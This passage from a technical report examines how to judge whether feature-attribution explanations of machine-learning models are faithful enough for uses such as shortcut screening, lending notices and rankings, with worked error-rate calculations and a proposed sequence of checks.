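The researchers demonstrated the approach on a network that finds lesions in breast X-rays. They compared two heat map methods on 150 synthetic images, half of which contained a lesion in a known place. Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network to see how the output changes, while Eigen CAM shows the main pattern of activity in the network's feature maps. Ablation CAM's maps overlapped with the lesions much more than Eigen CAM's did.

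When Lago and colleagues changed the radiation dose or rotated the image, the heat maps varied noticeably even though the network's accuracy stayed stable. They treat this as a weakness of the explanation methods and recommend checking consistency first. But a network can be equally accurate on two versions of an image while relying on different parts of each, and a faithful map should then change. One of their examples is a 50-degree rotation, which is not a slight change for most image networks. A developer would need to check how the network's own responses changed to tell whether the method is unstable or the map accurately reflects an unstable network.

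The card rightly reports plausibility separately from fidelity. Plausibility measures overlap with the lesion, whose position Lago and colleagues call "ground truth", but that position is a fact about the image, not the network. Misleading information can also do harm, and they cite a study in which people reading medical images performed worse after seeing deliberately incorrect computer marks. A hospital comparing two devices would need both the fidelity results and the overlap with lesions, and would have to decide for itself how high they should be.

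## How faithful must a method be before its output is relied on?

There is plenty of advice on how to test and report explanations, but hardly any on what score is good enough. A few researchers have set numerical cutoffs, but none of them based their cutoffs on the harm a wrong explanation would do. That harm depends on what people do with the explanation, so a method can be good enough for one use and not for another.

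### What researchers ask for

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attributions. The first five items define what the scores mean by specifying the model output they explain, what counts as a feature, the baseline, the value function or other rule for altering inputs, and the path or sampling scheme. Sarpong and Commey also want studies to state which axioms the method satisfies and how large its approximation error is. As evidence, they ask for at least one sanity check with scrambled weights or labels, one measure of faithfulness, one measure of stability, and a list of known failures that are plausible in the setting.

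The checklist sets no pass mark for any item and is presented as a proposal, not a community standard. One of its worked examples shows how little a score can mean without a reference point. In the example, TreeSHAP scores for a model's predicted probability of default have an infidelity of 0.012 under slight random changes to the input. Infidelity is a squared error, so the scores typically mispredict the change in probability by $\sqrt{0.012} \approx 0.11$, or 11 percentage points. If slight changes usually move the probability by less than that, giving every feature a score of zero would have lower infidelity than SHAP. The example also lists no sampling error because TreeSHAP's calculation is exact, although the baseline is a sample of 1,000 records.

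Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, a paper they revised in April 2026, object that developers usually invent an algorithm and then look for uses. They propose the reverse order:

1. Find out what information the users need.
2. Turn that need into a formal problem.
3. Design a method that solves the problem.
4. Prove as much as possible about the method.
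5. Test it on data with known ground truth.
6. Only then improve other qualities, such as robustness.

In their examples, a regulator may ask whether sex or race unduly affects a hiring model, a physician may ask whether a clinical model relies on features with no biological relevance, and a developer may ask which features a model doesn't use. They argue that no single explanation can answer all three questions. They also find that existing guidelines for trustworthy AI, including one from the World Health Organization and the International Telecommunication Union, are too abstract to settle how to handle a particular use.

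Haufe and colleagues set one firm condition, also used in the suppressor benchmarks, that a method must not credit a feature that has no statistical association with the target. They consider this necessary for diagnosing models, for scientific discovery and for choosing what to change in the world. The case is good for discovery but weaker for diagnosing a model. In one of their examples, $X_1 = Y - X_2$, and the model recovers the target $Y$ by adding $X_1$ and $X_2$. They point out that intervening on $X_2$ would not change the model's output. If $Y = 1$ and $X_2$ rises from 3 to 5, $X_1$ falls from −2 to −4 and the output stays at 1. But if somebody edits only the recorded value of $X_2$, $X_1$ stays at −2 and the output rises to 3. The edited record is the relevant case for a regulator who asks whether two people whose records differ only in $X_2$ get different results, and the answer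 is yes.

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, look for consistency instead of ground truth, which they think is generally unavailable. A method must first be robust by itself:

$$d'(z_i, z_j) < \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; d(E(z_i), E(z_j)) < \delta, \qquad d'(z_i, z_j) > \varepsilon' \;\Rightarrow\; d(E(z_i), E(z_j)) > \delta'$$

Here $z$ is an input together with its output, $E(z)$ is the explanation, and $d'$ and $d$ measure distances between cases and between explanations. Explanations should be similar for similar cases and different for different cases. Several robust methods with the same goal must then agree on the explanation, without agreeing just as closely on cases that ought to differ. Schuster and Boge leave all the tolerances to the context.

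A correct explanation can fail these criteria. For example, a linear model's gradients are perfectly faithful but the same at every input. Schuster and Boge accept such exceptions but expect them to be rare. They also accept that consistent explanations can be wrong, as in the GPT-2 experiment, where attribution methods agreed with each other far better than with the effects of steering.

Disagreement between methods is just as hard to interpret. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Before concluding that two methods really disagree, Sarpong and Commey would check that both explain the same output and features, that both use the same value function and baseline, and that a longer run would not change either result much. Getting the same result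 twice is even weaker evidence of faithfulness. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT all have perfect repeatability because the calculations there involved no randomness.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, would stop giving users after-the-fact explanations. They want domain experts to certify how well a system performs, much as professional bodies certify doctors without inspecting their brains, and would leave attribution tools to developers for debugging. They argue that if an explanation matched the model completely, the model was never a black box. If the match were incomplete, users would need a second explanation of how the first relates to the model, then a third for the second, and so on.

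The argument works against a claim to have explained the whole model, but not against a narrow claim such as "this prediction changes if the postcode changes". That claim is incomplete, but anyone with access to the model can check whether it is true. Certifying performance can also miss a model's reliance on a shortcut, because the model performs well on any test data that contain the same shortcut. A performance certificate also doesn't meet a lender's obligation to give applicants accurate reasons.

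One of Afroogh and colleagues' own examples suggests that attributions can help reveal a flawed model. A language model chose brain-scan protocols, and Integrated Gradients highlighted words whose removal sharply reduced the model's performance. Experts found that the highlighted words often did not include the clinically decisive ones. Afroogh and colleagues first say that the attributions misrepresented the model's reasoning, but later acknowledge that the model may have relied on the wrong words. The drop in performance supports the second explanation, which would mean the attributions correctly showed a flaw in the model.

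### The few numerical cutoffs

The colour-counting benchmark and SMERF both use a pass mark of 0.5, but on different measures, and neither pass mark is based on a practical use. In *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, Sriram and Conati (2023) add formal thresholds to an existing test of sensitivity, which they treat as one aspect of faithfulness.

*Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* applies a robustness cutoff to a real medical system that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays and comes with Grad-CAM maps. It tests robustness because the framework excludes the available fidelity metrics as unvalidated. The measure divides the change in a map by the change in the image, with 0 as the best value and 1 as the worst. A result passes if it falls in the best tenth of this scale, from 0 to 0.1. Grad-CAM passed with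 an average of 0.082, but the standard deviation was 0.108, so some images must have exceeded 0.1. A blank map that never changed would get a perfect 0. Dividing every score in a map by ten would also cut the result to a tenth without making the map more accurate.

In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) present REX, a system that estimates the quality of each explanation. If the estimate falls below a cutoff, REX withholds both the explanation and the prediction and leaves the decision to a person. The operator can set the cutoff so that REX withholds as many cases as people have time to handle, or a share equal to the share of bad explanations in the training data.

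In the main experiments with REX, an explanation counted as unfaithful if it was among the 10% least faithful in its data set. By that standard, 10% fail and 90% pass regardless of how good the explanations are overall. On five data sets, REX ranked a good explanation above a bad one between 67% and 99% of the time. Its task was somewhat easier because the faithfulness and stability scores it received as inputs were also used to make the labels. Ranking explanations by the model's confidence in its predictions was not a reliable substitute. On sleep-stage data, this put the good explanation first only 24% of the time, so the confident predictions tended to have the worse explanations.

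A cutoff is also useless if the score runs the wrong way. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026), which aims at "trust certification", defines fidelity as

$$F_k(x) = 1 - \frac{|f(x) - f(x_{\setminus F_k})|}{|f(x)| + \epsilon}$$

where $x_{\setminus F_k}$ is the input with its $k$ top-ranked features set to their averages and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. The accompanying text interprets a value near 1 as a sign that removing these features clearly shifts the prediction. The formula gives the opposite. If removing them lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.1, fidelity is 0.11, and if removing them changes nothing, it is 1. A certificate that required at least 0.8 would accept the useless explanation and reject the good one.

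*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) sensibly recommends stricter verification as the stakes rise, but it gives developers no numerical threshold to meet.

### Working out a requirement

The calculations from here on are original to this report and use illustrative inputs. Suppose a developer uses an attribution method to screen 1,000 models for a shortcut that 10% of them use. The method has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, so it flags 80 of the 100 models that use the shortcut and 90 of the 900 that don't. Only 80 of the 170 flagged models, or 47%, therefore use the shortcut. Of the 830 unflagged models, 20 use it, or 2.4%.

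In general, if a share $\pi$ of the models use the shortcut, the sensitivity is $s$ and the specificity is $c$, then

$$P(\text{shortcut} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)(1-c)}$$

For flags to be right 90% of the time in this example, the specificity has to be about 0.99. Showing that a method is this good requires a large benchmark. A method with a specificity of 0.99 would raise no false alarms on $n$ clean cases with probability $0.99^n$, which falls below 5% at $n = 299$. So the developer needs about 300 clean cases with no false alarms to be 95% confident that the specificity is at least 0.99. If there is one false alarm, the developer needs about 470 clean cases.

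The requirement depends heavily on how common the shortcut is. The table keeps the sensitivity at 0.8.

| Share of models with the shortcut | Flags that are right, at specificity 0.9 | Unflagged models with the shortcut, at specificity 0.9 | Specificity needed for 90% of flags to be right | Clean cases needed, with no false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.2% | 0.999 | 3,300 |
| 10% | 47% | 2.4% | 0.990 | 300 |
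| 30% | 77% | 8.7% | 0.962 | 80 |
| 50% | 89% | 18.2% | 0.911 | 33 |

Each case should be a separately trained model, since running 300 images through one network mostly tests that network. Published experiments fall far short of this standard. Hasić and colleagues had at most 15 clean cases per group, and each case was a prediction rather than a model. The best threshold for the watermark maps that Clark and colleagues studied would give a sensitivity and specificity of about 0.57 each. If 10% of models used the shortcut, a flagged model would have only a 13% chance of using it.

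Being right 90% of the time isn't always a sensible goal, because false alarms and misses rarely cost the same. Let $C_F$ be the cost of a false alarm and $C_M$ the extra cost of missing a shortcut instead of catching it. The average cost per model is

$$\pi(1-s)\,C_M + (1-\pi)(1-c)\,C_F$$

Lowering the cutoff on the attribution score raises both the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate. It pays as long as the gain in sensitivity, divided by the rise in the false-alarm rate, is greater than

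$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,C_F}{\pi\,C_M}$$

Suppose again that 10% of models use the shortcut, and that a miss causes a loss of 50 units. A false alarm might cause a loss of 1 unit if the developer only examines flagged models more closely, or 50 if the developer scraps them.

| Policy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Average cost if a false alarm costs 1 | Average cost if a false alarm costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
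| Strict cutoff | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.09 | 5.50 |
| Loose cutoff | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 18.25 |
| Flag every model | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 45.00 |
| Flag no model | 0 | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

When false alarms do little harm, the loose cutoff is best, even though only about one flag in five is right. The strict cutoff then does worse than ignoring the attributions and examining every model. When a flag means scrapping the model, deploying every model without looking at the attributions is better than using either cutoff. A method therefore has to beat not only random guessing but also "flag every model" and "flag no model", given how much harm false alarms and misses do in the actual use.

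### What each use demands

A method used for screening mainly needs to be sensitive, provided that somebody checks each flag before acting on it. The other uses involve claims about amounts or order, so two error rates for a yes-or-no question aren't enough.

When a lender sends a notice stating its reasons, every reason needs to be right. If each is right with probability 0.95 and the errors are independent, a notice with four reasons is completely right 81% of the time, so about 1,900 of every 10,000 such notices would have at least one wrong reason. For 95% of the notices to be completely right, each reason would have to be right with probability 0.987. The lender can avoid much of this problem by calculating the scores exactly. With ten factors and one reference profile, exact Shapley values take only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ runs of the model. The lender must still justify its reference profile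 and its way of dividing joint effects, as Shanklin and colleagues argue.

An attribution used to advise someone on what to change must get the direction of the effect right and estimate its size accurately enough to show whether the decision would change. Suppose a lender approves applications with a predicted risk below 0.25, an applicant's risk is 0.31, and an attribution suggests that closing some accounts would lower it by 0.09, to 0.22. If the actual reduction were 0.02 smaller, the applicant would still be approved, but if it were 0.04 smaller, the applicant could follow the advice and be rejected. The method's average faithfulness hardly matters here, because the lender can check the advice by entering the proposed change and running the model once.

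The applicant may also want to become less likely to default, and running the model can't confirm that the advice will achieve this. Haufe and colleagues compare the problem with treating a symptom, which can change a diagnostic model's output without curing the disease. They cite a proof by Karimi and colleagues that reliable advice of this kind generally requires complete knowledge of what causes what. Even advice that is correct about the output may stop being correct when the lender retrains its model.

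For a ranking, the error has to be small compared with the gaps between scores. If two scores have independent errors, each with standard error $\sigma$, the gap must be at least $2.33\,\sigma$ to rank them correctly 95% of the time. Scores of 0.15 and 0.20 therefore need a standard error of at most about 0.02. If 100 background rows give a standard error of 0.1, as in the earlier Gaussian example, reaching 0.02 takes about 2,500 rows. An analyst who can't use that many should report a tie. This calculation covers only the error in estimating a chosen quantity, and reducing that error doesn't make the ranking more useful if the quantity is the wrong one.

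### Do benchmark results carry over to real models?

These error rates usually come from benchmarks that use models with a known answer. Haufe and colleagues hold that such benchmarks can only partially validate a method, because they can't cover every realistic situation, but that one counterexample can invalidate it. *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* likewise treats synthetic benchmarks as a way to find incorrect methods, not to confirm correct ones.

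Failing an easy benchmark can be stronger evidence about a method than passing it. Suppose a method is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable on real models, and an easy benchmark passes 95% of reliable methods but also 60% of unreliable ones. A pass raises the probability that the method is reliable from 50% to only 61%, while a failure lowers it to 11%. A harder benchmark, which fewer unreliable methods could pass, would make a pass more informative.

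Failures count this heavily only if the benchmark tests the claim the user cares about. For example, exact Shapley values fail an answer key based on small steps, and a faithful method fails a key that forbids credit for suppressors. Poor settings, such as too few samples, can also cause a failure that is only weak evidence against the method itself.

A developer learns less from a method passing a benchmark, partly because benchmark designers remove complications on purpose. Domeniconi and colleagues gave all their shapes the same range of backgrounds, whereas many ImageNet classes mostly appear with particular backgrounds, which a network can use to identify the class. Lee and colleagues say their hand-set networks provide a controlled environment and aren't meant to imitate real applications. When they trained ordinary networks on the same tasks, Integrated Gradients did better on one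 behaviour and worse on another.

No study seems to have ranked attribution methods on both synthetic and real models and measured how well the rankings agree, probably because the correct attributions for real models aren't known. Katakam came closest by testing methods on synthetic tasks and then on census and credit data, and found that no method was best throughout.

Rankings of methods don't carry over reliably from one benchmark model to another. On Katakam's synthetic data, LIME came second of five methods when the rule was linear and last when it involved interactions. On the invented birds, with the same pictures for every network, the order of four methods for VGG16 has a rank correlation of 0.8 with their order for the vision transformer but only 0.2 with their order for ResNet-50. A developer whose network and data both differ from the benchmark's should expect at least as much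 change.

Researchers could test attribution methods on real models, where the correct attributions are unknown, by making realistic changes to real inputs and ranking the methods by how well their scores predict the changes in output. They could then compare that ranking with the one from synthetic data. Until somebody does this on a large scale, developers can narrow the gap between synthetic tests and real use by making the benchmark resemble their own problem. Wilming and colleagues recommend that simulations with realistic ground truth from the same field become common practice, because the harm from suppressors is hard to estimate and may differ between fields. Haufe and colleagues cite a benchmark of this kind that adds synthetic lesions to real brain scans.

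### A sequence of checks

The steps below run roughly from cheap to expensive, so that a poor method drops out early.

1. Write down the claim that the scores will support, the action that will follow, and the cost of each kind of error. Record the model output, the features, the baseline and the value function.
2. Find out whether running the model can answer the question without an attribution. *XAudit* (2022) calls a feature sensitive if changing it changes the prediction, proves that auditors can test for this, and gives one procedure that uses no explanations.
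3. Compare the software's scores with exact values on a small model. Lago and colleagues describe a similar check that uses a transparent model such as a decision tree. Then explain some real cases again with new random seeds and new background rows.
4. Run the same evaluation on scores that ignore the model, such as random scores or equal scores for all features. For images, add an edge filter, which *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* used for comparison. Stop if the method doesn't clearly beat all of them.
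5. Train models of the same type on similar data, some with a planted shortcut and some without, as Adebayo and colleagues did. Measure both error rates and compare them with the requirement from step 1.
6. Turn the explanation of the deployed model into a prediction about a realistic change to the input. Make the change and run the model.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 when the model changes, and report the failures along with the successes.

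Step 6 lowers the standard the attribution method has to meet. In the screening example, a flag was right 47% of the time. Suppose the developer follows each flag with a direct test that has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, and whose errors are independent of the method's. A model that is flagged and then fails the direct test has a 94% probability of using the shortcut, so the attribution method no longer needs a specificity of 0.99. But the direct test can't detect any of the 2.4% of unflagged models that use the shortcut unless the developer also tests a sample of unflagged models.

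*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of confirmation. A language model drafts an explanation from SHAP scores and other evidence, then splits the draft into separate claims. It tests the doubtful claims by editing the input and rerunning the target model, with up to three tests per claim. The final explanation keeps the claims that the tests corroborate, removes or rewrites those they refute, and drops those with inconclusive results or marks them as uncertain.

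The researchers tested the method on 41 scenarios from Crafter, a survival game, with three models trained to play in different ways. To score an explanation, they had a second language model use it to make five predictions about what the player would do in edited situations, then ran the player to check them. Verification raised the share of correct predictions from 17% to 46%, while asking the model that wrote the explanation to reflect on its own draft raised it only to 18%. All three versions scored at least 0.96 out of 1 for fluency, so readers could not have identified the better explanations by how well they read.

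The comparison somewhat favours the new system, because the scoring uses the same kind of edits as the verification. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that the tests may be easier for an explanation with a few simple claims. Even with verification, more than half of the predictions were wrong.

Refuting an attribution takes as much care as confirming one. Kim and colleagues treat a claim as refuted if removing a supposedly critical feature leaves the model's action unchanged. This does refute the claim that the model needed the feature, but the model may still have used it. In the earlier OR model, the output falls only when both features are off, so removing either one alone leaves it unchanged. Before rejecting an attribution, the evaluator should therefore remove likely substitutes together as well as one at a time. If removing them together produces an input unlike any real one, the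 result is inconclusive.
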